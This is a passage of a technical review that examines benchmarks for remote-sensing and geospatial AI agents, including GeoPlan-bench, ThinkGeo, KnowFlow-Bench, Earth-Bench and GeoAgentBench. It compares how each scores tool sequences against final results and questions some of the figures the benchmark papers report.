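GeoPlan-bench, a set of 1,244 remote-sensing tasks, falls between assessing a written plan and running it on mock tools. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built it for *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* by working backwards from solutions to questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated graphs of which tools depend on which in fields such as agriculture and disaster response. The team extracted paths through these graphs from a starting tool to a final one. GPT-4o-mini then generated realistic parameters for each path and wrote a question that the path would answer.

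The questions are supposed to leave out data sources, methods and tools, so the agent has to work them out. Filters removed 663 of the 1,907 original questions, most often because a question didn't fit its field or its path didn't match the intended difficulty. Each remaining question has a known solution, but language models composed it, with imagined parameters.

The main score concerns "key" tools, meaning those that a language model judges indispensable. Let $P^*$ be the tools in the reference path and $K^*$ the key ones among them, and let $P$ and $K$ be the same for the agent's plan. Then

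$$\text{recall} = \frac{|K^* \cap P|}{|K^*|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|K \cap P^*|}{|K|},$$

and F1 is their harmonic mean. In the lake example, suppose the reference path is image search, cloud mask, water index, change detection and area statistics, and the judge marks the image search, water index and change detection as key. An agent plans an image search, a water index and area statistics, and the judge considers all three key to its plan. Recall is 2/3, precision is 1 and F1 is 0.8. Forgetting the cloud mask costs nothing, because the judge didn't mark it as key. Shuffling the steps would cost nothing either, because the formula ignores order.

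A path-similarity score covers both of these gaps by finding the lowest total penalty for editing the agent's path into the reference. Adding or deleting a tool carries a larger penalty if the tool is central to many workflows, while swapping a tool for a similar one carries a small penalty. Finally, a language model compares two agents' plans at a time for completeness, and the wins and losses determine each agent's Elo rating, as in chess.

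Li and colleagues compared six agent designs, all running on GPT-4o-mini:

| Design | Key-tool F1 | Path similarity | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| EarthAgent: specialist sub-agents in three layers | 0.63 | 0.68 | 1068 |
| Debate: three agents criticise each other's plans | 0.57 | 0.62 | 1031 |
| AFlow: automatic search for a good workflow | 0.44 | 0.68 | 993 |
| Plan&Execute: the whole plan up front | 0.43 | 0.47 | 974 |
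| Chain of thought: one prompt to think step by step | 0.42 | 0.55 | 981 |
| ReAct | 0.37 | 0.47 | 963 |

By the usual Elo formula, EarthAgent would win about 65% of its comparisons with ReAct. AFlow's paths resemble the references as closely as EarthAgent's do, but AFlow leaves out most of the key tools, which is why the benchmark needs more than one score.

Li and colleagues designed EarthAgent themselves, with layers that run from data preparation through analysis to final synthesis. The benchmark's solutions come from graphs with the same kind of dependency, which probably gives EarthAgent an advantage. ReAct had a clear disadvantage because no tools ran. A language model simulated the result of each call and was instructed to make it help solve the problem, so the ReAct agent was unlikely to see errors or surprising values that it could adjust to.

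Li and colleagues built GeoPlan-bench partly because they objected to ThinkGeo's short, isolated tasks and to its scoring, which they say depends on the step-by-step trace of a ReAct agent and so makes it hard to compare agents that plan in other ways. The scoring objection is fair for the step-level scores, which compare each call with a ReAct-style solution, but less fair for ThinkGeo as a whole, since an agent of any design can produce a final answer. Chen and colleagues also extracted workflows from ThinkGeo's annotated solutions and tested their own planner on them. GeoPlan-bench's scoring doesn't depend on a ReAct trace, but it has the opposite bias, because imagined results favour agents that don't need to look at results.

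### What mock tools can and can't check

A mock tool can at least reject a bad call. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SimCRAFT*, describe a mock engine for satellite workflows that makes three checks on every call:

- The arguments have the right types and permitted values.
- The input file exists, which means that an earlier step has produced it.
- The data suit the tool. A vegetation index that needs near-infrared light, for example, won't run on an image without that band.

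The engine also deliberately returns an occasional error, such as too much cloud cover, so that agents can practise recovering. Its main purpose is to filter training data for a small planning model. It rejected 13.6% of 16,200 trajectories written by language models, and many of the rejected ones might have seemed correct to a reader.

The engine never runs the standard geospatial software on a real image, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't measure whether the resulting change maps, classifications or statistics are correct. Their small model's planning success rate of 83.2%, almost equal to GPT-5's 83.8%, therefore applies only to plans. The vehicle mask that included a swimming pool could have passed all three checks, because the arguments were valid, the mask existed and the image suited the tool.

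### Replacing a step, inserting one or changing a parameter

Planted errors make it possible to test dynamic adjustment, and the workflow graph gives a precise way to describe it. Chen and colleagues define three repairs. An agent can replace the failed step with another tool, insert a new step before it, or keep the step and change its parameters. Write the failed call as $f_\theta(x)$, where $f$ is the tool, $\theta$ its settings and $x$ its input data. The repairs, and a plain retry, then look like this:

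| Response | New call | Example from the lake task |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | $f_\theta(x)$ | The masking server timed out, so the agent calls it again |
| Change a parameter | $f_{\theta'}(x)$ | No image has less than 5% cloud, so the agent raises the limit to 20% |
| Replace the step | $g(x)$ | The masking tool is no longer available, so the agent uses another one |
| Insert a step | $f_\theta(s(x))$ | A radar image is too grainy for the water detector, so the agent runs a noise filter first |

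A parameter change does not alter the graph's structure. Replacement puts a new node in the old position and keeps its arrows. Insertion changes the structure. The agent removes the arrow from the previous step to the failed step, then adds one arrow from the previous step to the new step and another from the new step to the failed step. Chen and colleagues give a case similar to the radar example. If an object detector fails on a radar image because of low contrast, their agent's rule is to insert a step that suppresses speckle, the grain typical of such images.

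The table also shows why a retry can't supply a missing step: a retry sends the same input to the same tool with the same settings. That can work if the cause of the failure was temporary, like a server timeout. But if the image is too grainy, every retry will fail for the same reason, because no step has produced the filtered image $s(x)$.

ToolMaze tests this difference. Zhu and colleagues plant faults that are either temporary or permanent, and that either produce an error message or silently return a plausible but wrong result. These are the average recovery rates of nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, when the prompt warned them that tools might fail:

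| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Wrong result, no error message | 27.7% | 17.6% |

To recover from a permanent fault, a model has to find another route, or stop if there isn't one. The models are good at retrying, the only response that requires no understanding of the workflow. They are much worse at changing the route, and worse still when they have to detect the fault themselves.

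*FRAMEWORKERS* (2026), a system for producing videos, was tested directly on inserting a missing step, which ToolMaze doesn't specifically test. In 495 cases, the plan lacked a step that produces something a later step needs, and the system had to find the gap and add the step in the right place. It succeeded in 494. However, the system gave the replanning model a structured report of the failure and descriptions of the relevant sub-agents. Working out which step to insert may be fairly easy once the gap has been reported, but a silent fault produces no such report.

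When a plan fails, an agent is sometimes right to stop. *OceanMind* (2026), a system for ocean analysis, limits how many times it can replan, reuses valid results from earlier steps, and stops with an explicit failure message if it finds no valid repair. A benchmark that gave credit only for finished workflows would penalise stopping, but ToolMaze counts a sensible stop as a recovery when the task has no alternative route.

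### When several plans are valid

As with individual calls, scoring against a single reference can penalise a good alternative. An analyst could measure the lake with a different water index, or skip the index and have a segmentation model outline the water. According to *DynSTEER* (2026), most methods for evaluating trajectories still rely on one reference path. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) points out that writing out every correct path by hand is unrealistic because the number of paths grows too quickly with the number of tools.

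Some benchmarks include more than one reference solution. Chen and colleagues' KnowFlow-Bench has two expert workflows for each task. *AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates programming agents, merges several successful runs of a task into one branching reference, so each branch is a known solution. The reference still lacks any solution that none of those runs used. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by building the graph of solution paths before writing the question, which lets them list every valid path. Their most complex tasks have six valid paths on average. However, the list is complete only because the agent is limited to a fixed set of simulated tools, whereas a real analyst could use others.

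Graph matching is more flexible about order. WorFBench accepts any of the valid orderings it lists, and GeoPlan-bench deducts little for swapping similar tools. Neither works well for a plan that divides the work differently from the reference. If the reference has separate steps for finding images and masking clouds, and the model writes "prepare cloud-free images", that step can match at most one of the two. Steps of the wrong size were one of the four common faults that Qiao and colleagues found in GPT-4's low-scoring plans. Some of those steps were too coarse to carry out, but a matching program can't easily distinguish them from steps that differ only in style and are reasonable.

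A language model used as a judge can make that distinction. Sun and colleagues have one grade each plan against the task's requirements. The model doesn't count a departure from the reference plan as a logic error if the alternative is feasible and respects the constraints. The scores therefore depend on the model's knowledge of the field, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can be biased or make mistakes.

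The remaining option is to score only the final product. This treats every route equally, but it doesn't show where a run went wrong. The benchmark also has to accept a range of answers, as in the vehicle example, because two good cloud masks will give slightly different areas for the lake. A range wide enough for every sound method may also accept the result of an unsound one. For example, if clouds cover very little of the lake, an agent that never masked them will pass.

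## What happens when the same agents take both kinds of test?

Chen and colleagues ran the same agent designs on ThinkGeo, a step-by-step tool-use benchmark, and on KnowFlow-Bench, their own workflow benchmark. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the model, a ReAct agent succeeded on 89.5% of the complex KnowFlow-Bench tasks but only 9.0% of the ThinkGeo tasks. This may be surprising, since a whole workflow sounds harder than a few tool calls. Other studies also suggest that agents do better on workflow tests, though by a smaller margin, and some of Chen and colleagues' figures are doubtful.

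### What counts as success on each benchmark

ThinkGeo's 436 tasks all use optical images. A task might be to find the distance in metres between two objects or to count the buildings inside a given zone. Most tasks require two to five of the 14 tools, and the tools actually run.

Shabbir and colleagues use GTA's step-level scores in ThinkGeo but score the final answer differently. GTA compares strings of text, which can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording. For ThinkGeo, they wrote evaluation questions for each task, and GPT-4o-mini uses them to judge whether the agent's answer is right. An agent that makes every call correctly can still get the final answer wrong if, for example, a tool miscounts cars.

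For KnowFlow-Bench, Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write descriptions of 162 kinds of remote-sensing task. Experts then wrote two complete workflows for each, 324 in all, as sequences of function calls with every parameter filled in. The tools include GDAL, a standard software library for geospatial data, and deep-learning tools for jobs such as detecting objects or changes. The expert workflows are the reference for both the procedure and the final output.

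Chen and colleagues report four measures on both benchmarks:

- **Task success rate** is the share of tasks in which the agent completes the workflow and gets a final result that matches the reference in meaning and in numbers, "with minimal human intervention".
- **First-pass accuracy** is the share of tasks that the agent completes successfully with its initial workflow unchanged.
- **Tool calls** are the total number of calls the agent makes in a task.
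- **Interventions** are the number of times a person has to step in or confirm something.

### The scores for Claude 4 Sonnet

Chen and colleagues compared their agent, CangLing-KnowFlow, with three simpler designs: a bare model with tools, a ReAct agent, and Reflexion, which writes a critique of a failed attempt and uses it in the next one.

CangLing-KnowFlow has a library of 1,008 workflow outlines written by experts. It retrieves the outline that best fits the request, adapts it to the data and runs the steps. If a step fails, the agent looks in its memory for a repair that worked in a similar case, and asks the language model for a new one if it finds nothing. After a successful repair, the agent saves the new workflow in the library. If it can't repair the failure, it writes a rule for next time.

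| Benchmark | Agent | Success | First-pass accuracy | Tool calls | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowFlow-Bench, complex tasks | Bare model with tools | 84.7% | 61.1% | 17.2 | 7.3 |
| | ReAct | 89.5% | 66.4% | 14.1 | 5.1 |
| | Reflexion | 90.6% | 67.7% | 13.5 | 4.7 |
| | CangLing-KnowFlow | 95.1% | 76.2% | 7.8 | 0.8 |
| ThinkGeo | ReAct | 9.0% | 7.8% | about 13.5 | about 16 |
| | Reflexion | 10.0% | 8.9% | about 13 | about 14 |
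| | CangLing-KnowFlow | 20.3% | 17.5% | about 9 | about 7 |

The 13.5 is a guess. The published table has "~1350" in that cell and "~1250" in a similar cell for GPT-4, but the neighbouring values are all between 9 and 13, so both numbers are probably missing a decimal point.

The planning agent more than doubles ReAct's score on ThinkGeo. On KnowFlow-Bench it beats ReAct by only 5.6 points, partly because ReAct's score is already high enough to leave little room for improvement.

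Choosing the right tools doesn't guarantee a workflow that succeeds at the first attempt. Without any agent framework, Claude 4 Sonnet had an F1 score of 93.8% for tool selection and got 93.2% of the parameters right. Yet a ReAct agent with the same model completed only 66.4% of complex tasks at the first pass. The F1 score measures tool choices, while first-pass accuracy measures whole tasks, and a single bad call can make a task fail. It's also unclear what first-pass accuracy means for a ReAct agent, because it doesn't write an initial workflow that could be run without changes.

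### Why ThinkGeo scores are so low

The age of the models explains part of it. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that GPT-5 in a basic ReAct loop answered 21.1% of ThinkGeo's questions correctly, slightly more than CangLing-KnowFlow did with Claude 4 Sonnet. GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models available, still reached only 26.4% in an agent that checks each tool result before relying on it. Not all of the improvement comes from the models, because Liu and colleagues also used their own tools. With those tools and checks, the old GPT-4o scored 14.1%, compared with 9.8% in ThinkGeo's original set-up.

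Poor planning doesn't seem to be the main reason either. Wang and colleagues, who built the small planning model SimCRAFT, scored the planned sequence of tools on ThinkGeo rather than the final answers. A sequence passed if it could run and was close enough to the expert one. GPT-4 passed on 61.8% of the tasks, while Chen and colleagues report a 9.5% success rate for it in a ReAct loop.

Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Before Autonomy*, found a similar gap when they reanalysed ThinkGeo's updated results, which now cover 486 tasks, 50 of them on radar images. On the optical images, GPT-4o chose the right tool in 67.7% of steps but got only 9.8% of answers right. The older GPT-4-1106 chose the right tool more often (74.1%) but got fewer answers right (5.2%). Across 11 models, the rank correlation between tool selection and final answers was 0.40, which could easily be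 chance with so few models ($p = 0.23$). Tool selection was more strongly correlated with a second ThinkGeo score, for image-grounded answers (0.69, $p = 0.02$).

A better explanation is that the tools themselves often return wrong results. Liu and colleagues examined the runs of ThinkGeo's own agent with GPT-4o and found that:

- 91.7% of the tasks depended on what a tool reported about the image
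- 41.3% of those tasks included a wrong result from a tool that had run normally
- in 91.5% of the tasks with a wrong result, the error carried through to a wrong final answer

Multiplying these together gives

$$0.917 \times 0.413 \times 0.915 \approx 0.35,$$

so undetected tool errors account for wrong answers in about 35% of all tasks. That is a large share, but about 90% of GPT-4o's answers were wrong, so more than half of the failures must have other causes.

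One of those causes is that the model sometimes stops acting. In Shabbir and colleagues' original tests, 47.3% of GPT-4o's tool calls ended in an error. In 95.8% of these errors, the model wrote more reasoning or a summary when it should have called a tool or given an answer. It failed to continue the ReAct loop, a problem that has little to do with satellite images. A different prompt or harness might prevent much of it.

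The format of the answers matters too. Liu and colleagues' basic ReAct agent with GPT-5 scored 21.1% on ThinkGeo but 64.9% on Earth-Bench, even in the unguided version. Earth-Bench questions are multiple choice, while ThinkGeo requires the agent to produce the number itself. Angelidis and colleagues note that models with no tools get about 37% of Earth-Bench questions right.

*RSMeM* (2026), a paper on memory for remote-sensing agents, turned 100 ThinkGeo questions into multiple choice. The wrong options for numerical questions were between 0.35 and 2.2 times the right value. With four options, guessing would score 25%, about the same as the best agent scored on the open questions. An agent that overestimated an area by 20% would often still find that the right option was closest to its result.

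Finally, the agents rarely recover from a failure on ThinkGeo. The ReAct agent failed at the first pass on 33.6% of complex KnowFlow-Bench tasks but eventually completed about two thirds of those. On ThinkGeo, it failed at the first pass on 92.2% of tasks and eventually completed only about one in 77 of those. One would expect this difference if KnowFlow-Bench failures usually produce an error message and ThinkGeo failures usually don't. When a tool returns a plausible but wrong number, neither the agent nor a person watching it has an obvious reason to step in.

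### Expert outlines for the same tasks

CangLing-KnowFlow has a big advantage on KnowFlow-Bench because its library covers the same 162 tasks as the test. For each task, experts wrote both the library's two to ten outlines and the benchmark's two reference workflows. The outlines are more general than the workflows and list steps such as correcting the image and then classifying the land cover, without naming the functions or parameters. The agent still has to fill in a lot, but unlike the ReAct agent, it can look up an expert's approach to every task on the test.

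A fairer comparison would also give the outlines to a simpler agent. Wang and colleagues, four of whom also worked on CangLing-KnowFlow, come close to this in their tests of SimCRAFT. They retrieved matching outlines from the same library and added them to GPT-4's prompt, without the components for repair or learning. GPT-4 planned 82.6% of the KnowFlow-Bench tasks successfully, compared with 83.7% for the full CangLing-KnowFlow agent using GPT-4. At least for planning, nearly all of the agent's ability can come from a strong model and a good set of outlines. A weak model benefits much less, as Qwen-2.5-7B reached only 50.2% with the same outlines.

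Chen and colleagues illustrate the value of the library with a task about detecting changes in buildings. The correct workflow includes a preprocessing step before the comparison of the images:

- The ReAct agent skipped the step, fed badly prepared data into the change-detection model, and got a poor result.
- Reflexion skipped it too. It noticed that the result was poor and tried a different model, but it never added the missing step.
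- CangLing-KnowFlow retrieved an outline that already contained the step, and got the right result.

CangLing-KnowFlow's plan included the step from the start because an expert had already written it into the outline, so the agent had no gap to find and repair. The case is therefore evidence for the library, not for dynamic adjustment. It is also a single example that Chen and colleagues chose to show their agent's strengths.

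### What the ablation can and can't separate

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system at a time to see how much each contributes. Chen and colleagues did this with Claude 4 Sonnet:

| Version | Success | First-pass accuracy | Tool calls | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 96.1% | 79.2% | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| Without learning from past runs | 92.8% | 73.6% | 7.9 | 1.2 |
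| Without dynamic adjustment | 91.5% | 75.9% | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Without the workflow library | 88.7% | 67.1% | 13.2 | 4.3 |

The full agent's results in the ablation are identical to its results on simple tasks, so the ablation probably doesn't include complex tasks, where dynamic adjustment might matter more.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the library is the most important part, since removing it lowers success the most. But all four figures in the row for the agent without the library are identical to those of the bare model with tools on simple tasks. If both sets are real measurements, dynamic adjustment and learning made no difference once the library was gone. That is hard to believe, because an agent that can repair its workflow should complete at least a few more tasks than one that can't. Chen and colleagues may have reused the bare model's results for this row. In that case, the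 row shows the effect of removing all three parts together, and the library's own contribution is unknown.

The row without dynamic adjustment has a different problem. If an agent can't change its workflow, its success rate should equal its first-pass accuracy, but the success rate is 91.5% and the first-pass accuracy is 75.9%. It's unclear from the definitions how the additional 15.6% of tasks succeeded. The agent may have simply retried them, or the people who intervened an average of 1.5 times per task may have corrected them.

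The gap between success and first-pass accuracy is also a weak measure of how well an agent adjusts. The full agent's gap is 16.9 points, but removing dynamic adjustment lowers success by only 4.6 points, so most of the gap must come from something else.

### How far to trust the KnowFlow-Bench figures

Human help makes the success rates hard to interpret. "Minimal" intervention has no stated limit, and the ReAct agent needed help 5.1 times per complex task. Its 89.5% success rate therefore reflects an agent and a person working together, and could be much lower without the person. Human help can't explain why CangLing-KnowFlow beats ReAct, though, because CangLing-KnowFlow needed less of it.

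The ThinkGeo figures raise a more serious question. On a task that usually takes two to five tools, the ReAct agent supposedly needed about 16 interventions and still succeeded only 9.0% of the time. Its success rates also closely match the ones that Shabbir and colleagues had published months earlier, for agents working without human help and mostly for different models:

| Model in Chen and colleagues' ReAct agent | Success | Model in ThinkGeo's original results | Correct answers |
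|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 7.2% | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.16% |
| GPT-4 | 9.5% | GPT-4-1106 | 9.46% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.0% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.95% |

All three agree after rounding. A score of 9.0% isn't possible for a single run of 436 tasks, since 39 successes would be 8.9% and 40 would be 9.2%. Most likely, the ReAct scores come from the original ThinkGeo paper and two of them are now labeled with the wrong model. If so, the 9.0% is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score, and the comparison with 89.5% is between two different models.

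The KnowFlow-Bench results also contain an odd pattern. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the difference between simple and complex tasks is a whole number for every agent and every measure. ReAct's success rate, for example, goes from 91.5% to 89.5%, its first-pass accuracy from 70.4% to 66.4%, and its tool calls from 11.1 to 14.1. The same is true of GPT-4 and Llama3-70B, which makes 48 whole-number differences in a row. Separate measurements reported to one decimal place would almost never produce this pattern. Some of the figures may be estimates or adjusted values, so small differences between them mean little.

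### Is the workflow benchmark really easier?

Wang and colleagues' test of SimCRAFT-7B is better evidence for the direction of the gap than the comparison of ReAct's 89.5% with its 9.0%. They tested the model on KnowFlow-Bench and ThinkGeo without training it on either, and scored its planned tool sequences the same way on both. It succeeded on 79.4% of KnowFlow-Bench tasks and 58.3% of ThinkGeo tasks. That gap of 21 points is much smaller than ReAct's 80.

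Even that gap is probably too large, because SimCRAFT also retrieves outlines from the CangLing-KnowFlow library, and these suit KnowFlow-Bench far better than they suit ThinkGeo. Wang and colleagues recognise this problem and added ThinkGeo to their tests because it is unconnected to the library.

Most of the remaining difference between the benchmarks seems to arise after planning. With GPT-4, CangLing-KnowFlow planned 83.7% of the KnowFlow-Bench tasks successfully, and Chen and colleagues report final success rates of 89.1% on simple tasks and 84.1% on complex ones, so a good plan on this benchmark almost always leads to a correct result. On ThinkGeo, GPT-4 planned 61.8% of tasks successfully, but its final success rate was 9.5% with ReAct and 16.8% with CangLing-KnowFlow. Either the tools in KnowFlow-Bench are much more reliable than those in ThinkGeo, or its success rate mostly measures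 whether the workflow was right.

A workflow benchmark therefore doesn't have to be harder than a step-by-step one. ThinkGeo's tasks are short, but its tools often misread images, and the agent has to answer an open question exactly right. *Bridging Perception and Action* (2026), which presents a planner for Earth-observation agents, used only 387 of ThinkGeo's tasks, chosen because the tools behave predictably on them. Scores on that subset aren't comparable with scores on the full benchmark, because the selection removes some of what makes ThinkGeo hard.

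## Why can an agent call the right tools and still get the wrong result?

An agent's list of tool calls leaves out much of what determines the result. The agent can give a tool the wrong settings, skip a step that all later steps depend on, or build on a wrong answer from a tool that ran normally, and most of its calls may still match the reference trajectory. An agent can also reach the right result with calls that match the reference poorly. How well a tool-use score reflects the result therefore depends on how the benchmark compares the agent's calls with the reference.

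### Four ways to compare a run with the reference

Several benchmarks on satellite images and maps use versions of the same four scores. The definitions here follow *GeoAgentBench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on spatial analysis. Let $T$ be the agent's sequence of tools and $T^*$ the reference sequence, which has $m$ steps.

The "any order" score ignores the order of the calls and any repeats. It is an F1 score, like GeoPlan-bench's score for key tools, but it covers all the tools. If $S$ and $S^*$ are the sets of different tools in the two sequences, precision is $|S \cap S^*|/|S|$, recall is $|S \cap S^*|/|S^*|$, and the score is

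$$F_1 = \frac{2|S \cap S^*|}{|S| + |S^*|}.$$

The "in order" score uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of tools that appears in the same order in both sequences, with gaps allowed:

$$\text{in order} = \frac{|\text{LCS}(T, T^*)|}{m}.$$

The "exact match" score allows no gaps. It uses the longest common prefix (LCP), which is the stretch from the first call up to the point where the sequences first differ:

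$$\text{exact match} = \frac{|\text{LCP}(T, T^*)|}{m}.$$

These scores look only at the names of the tools. Parameter execution accuracy (PEA) also checks the arguments. For each reference step $i$, a program searches backwards through the run for the agent's last attempt at that step:

$$\text{PEA} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[\text{the last attempt at step } i \text{ has the right tool and arguments}].$$

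An agent that misspells a setting, reads the error message and repeats the call correctly gets full credit, because Yu and colleagues reason that the final attempt determines what the step contributes to the result. Agents choose their own names for intermediate files, so the program matches those names to the reference's and checks that the files exist. It is lenient about style, such as a map's title.

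The last attempt isn't always the one that matters, though. An agent could get a step right, rerun it with a bad setting, and then go back to the file from the first run. The rule would then apply to the rerun, even though the agent used the first result.

### Three runs of the same task

Consider an invented task, loosely based on one in GeoAgentBench. A planner in Helsinki wants a map of the hottest neighbourhoods, based on readings from weather stations. The reference has six steps:

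1. Load the readings and the neighbourhood boundaries.
2. Reproject both from degrees of latitude and longitude to a local coordinate system in metres.
3. Interpolate the temperature between the stations.
4. Use zonal statistics to average the temperature in each neighbourhood.
5. Filter out the cooler neighbourhoods.
6. Draw the map.

The second step is easy to overlook, but it matters because at Helsinki's latitude a degree of longitude covers only about half the distance of a degree of latitude. A tool that interpolates in degrees therefore treats stations to the east and west as about twice as far away as they are, relative to stations to the north and south. The tool returns no error, and the temperatures look plausible.

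Three agents attempt the task. Run A skips the reprojection. Run B follows the reference but adds a harmless call after loading to check the data for gaps. Run C makes exactly the six reference calls but reprojects the data to a coordinate system that stretches east-west distances.

| | Any order | In order | Exact match | PEA | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: no reprojection | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.17 | at most 0.83 | Wrong |
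| Run B: extra check | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 | Right |
| Run C: wrong coordinate system | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | Wrong |

Run A uses five tools, all in the reference, so its precision is 1, its recall is 5/6 and its F1 is 10/11. Run B uses seven tools, six in the reference, so its precision is 6/7, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 12/13. The any-order score hardly separates a wrong map from a right one. Exact match doesn't separate them at all, because both runs depart from the reference at the second call.

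The in-order score does separate Run A from Run B, but it gives Run C full marks. Only PEA detects the problem in Run C, and it deducts just one sixth. An average over steps gives every step the same weight, while a single wrong coordinate system can spoil the whole map. (Run A's PEA could be lower than 0.83, since its interpolation reads a file that was never reprojected, and the program may count that as a second error.)

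### The same names for different formulas

The first three scores come from Earth-Bench, the satellite-image benchmark by Feng and colleagues. Yu and colleagues credit Feng's team for the approach but changed two of the formulas.

In Earth-Bench, the any-order score is recall alone, so extra tools cost nothing. The in-order score is much stricter than an LCS. It counts how many reference tools, starting from the first, appear in the right order in the agent's run, and it stops at the first one that is missing:

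$$\text{in order} = \frac{1}{m}\max\{k : t^*_1, \ldots, t^*_k \text{ appear in this order in } T\}.$$

Earth-Bench's parameter score also stops at the first mismatch, whether in the tool or in its arguments. The Helsinki runs show how much difference this makes:

| Score | Run | Earth-Bench formula | GeoAgentBench formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any order | A | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Any order | B | 1.00 | 0.92 |
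| In order | A | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Parameters | C | 0.17 | 0.83 |

Papers that use the same benchmark can calculate a metric differently under the same name. *RS-Claw* (2026), which presents an agent that explores its toolkit in stages, uses Earth-Bench's metric names but calculates exact match position by position. If an agent's tool sequence differed from the expected one only at the second of six steps, it would score 0.83 by that method and 0.17 by Earth-Bench's published formula. *RS-Claw* also scores each step's parameters separately, so an early error doesn't cancel the credit for later steps.

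### Better tool scores, fewer correct answers

Earth-Bench reports the sequence scores and the final result separately. Experts wrote the solution to each question as a Python program that calls the benchmark's tools. Running the program produced both the reference trajectory, including the arguments and output of every call, and the reference answer.

Each agent run then gets six scores. Four compare its calls with the reference. The other two are accuracy, the share of final answers that are right, and efficiency, the agent's number of calls divided by the reference's. Feng and colleagues call the first four scores "step-by-step", but the agent works from its own results, unlike in GTA's mode of that name.

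Models often rank differently at the two levels. On the unguided questions, GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 66.0%, compared with 51.4% for DeepSeek-V3.1. But DeepSeek-V3.1 did better on all four sequence scores, including the any-order score (78.3 to 68.7) and the parameter score (30.8 to 26.1). GPT-5 also made about 2.4 times as many calls as the experts did.

GPT-5's own results also vary in an unexpected way between types of data. "Products" are processed datasets, such as maps of surface temperature, while "RGB" images are ordinary colour pictures:

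| GPT-5, unguided questions | Products | RGB images |
|---|---|---|
| Any order | 60.0 | 76.6 |
| In order | 38.4 | 75.0 |
| Exact match | 31.5 | 59.6 |
| Parameters | 17.6 | 46.2 |
| Final accuracy | 75.0 | 59.3 |

On colour images, GPT-5 followed the experts much more closely but got fewer answers right. Feng and colleagues blame the tools that recognise objects in the images. Agents sometimes chose the same tools as the experts but got a different answer because the models behind those tools made mistakes. The same problem lowers scores on ThinkGeo. On products, GPT-5's low sequence scores and high accuracy suggest that it often found a valid route that the experts hadn't used.

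Final accuracy can also be misleading. LLaMA-4 answered 44.9% of the unguided questions correctly, but its any-order score was only 16.5 and it made fewer than a third as many calls as the experts. Models without tools score only about eight points lower, so most of LLaMA-4's accuracy probably has little to do with using tools.

Sequence scores are still somewhat useful. Across Earth-Bench's 13 models, Angelidis and colleagues calculated a rank correlation between any-order scores and accuracy of 0.68 on unguided questions and 0.78 on guided ones. A model that rarely finds the right tools usually gets few answers right. But among the six most accurate models, the correlation on unguided questions is −0.6, although five of them are within 2.3 points of each other in accuracy, so their order may be due to chance.

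A better test is to improve the sequence of calls and see whether the answers improve. In one comparison that Angelidis and colleagues report, three newer models received the correct order of tools as a hint:

| Model | Change in exact match | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | +27.0 points | +2.0 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | +28.9 points | +1.1 points |
| MiniMax M2.7 | +25.6 points | +4.4 points |

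Much better tool sequences improved the answers only slightly, so choosing the order of the tools doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle for these models.

### Right tools, but almost no maps

Yu and colleagues built GeoAgentBench, published in April 2026, to test whether a plausible workflow works when run in real software. It has 53 tasks in six areas, including hydrology and 3D modelling. They adapted 40 from GeoAnalystBench, an earlier set of spatial-analysis tasks, and took 13 from a textbook. The 117 tools are executable, and the reference workflows average 6.7 tool calls, with a maximum of 17.

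The older tasks needed a lot of work. GeoAnalystBench described an urban-heat analysis in seven broad steps, including interpolating temperatures and averaging them. But interpolation produces a grid, and the averages are for census blocks, which are polygons, so someone has to decide how to get from one to the other. Yu and colleagues added the missing zonal-statistics step, specified details such as the size of the grid, and checked that the new sequence of calls gave the same result as the original analysis.

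Every task ends in a map. GPT-4o, a vision-language model that can interpret images as well as text, compares the agent's map with the reference map and scores it from 0 to 100. The score depends on whether the data and locations are right and whether the map follows the requested style. GPT-4o scores each map three times.

Yu and colleagues tested seven models in four agent designs:

- The base agent calls tools and sees the results, but has no explicit reasoning step.
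- The ReAct agent reasons before each call.
- The fixed-plan agent, called Plan-and-Solve, writes the whole plan first and follows it without repairs.
- The combined agent, called Plan-and-React, writes a plan of subtasks and then works through each one in a ReAct loop. If a call fails, it can diagnose the problem and try again within that subtask.

GPT-4o's results show how far the sequence and the product can diverge:

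| Design with GPT-4o | Any order | In order | Map score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 69.0 | 51.5 | 51.0 |
| ReAct | 80.7 | 61.7 | 55.6 |
| Fixed plan | 83.6 | 61.6 | 3.7 |
| Combined | 79.6 | 61.4 | 59.1 |

GPT-4o chose its tools better with a fixed plan than in any other design, but its maps scored close to zero. Yu and colleagues explain that spatial workflows depend on details such as file paths and coordinate systems. A small mistake in the plan makes a call fail, and an agent that can't change the plan then fails the whole task.

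All seven models scored below 4 with a fixed plan, probably because most runs produced no usable map. With 53 tasks, one perfect map and 52 failures would give an average of 1.9, and two perfect maps would give 3.8. Claude scored 1.9 in all three rounds of judging, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 3.8.

Five of the seven models got their highest exact-match score with the fixed plan. GPT-4o scored 58.2, compared with 45.8 as a base agent and 38.6 in the combined design. An agent that never inspects its data or repairs a mistake makes few extra calls, so it has fewer chances to depart from the reference. Under exact match, a necessary repair counts as a departure, just as an error does.

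This result applies only to plans that are not repaired. Determining whether planning ahead is a bad idea in general would require a controlled comparison of planning styles.

### Does adding a plan to ReAct help?

Yu and colleagues recommend their combined design, and it produced the best maps for four of the seven models. These are the map scores for all of them:

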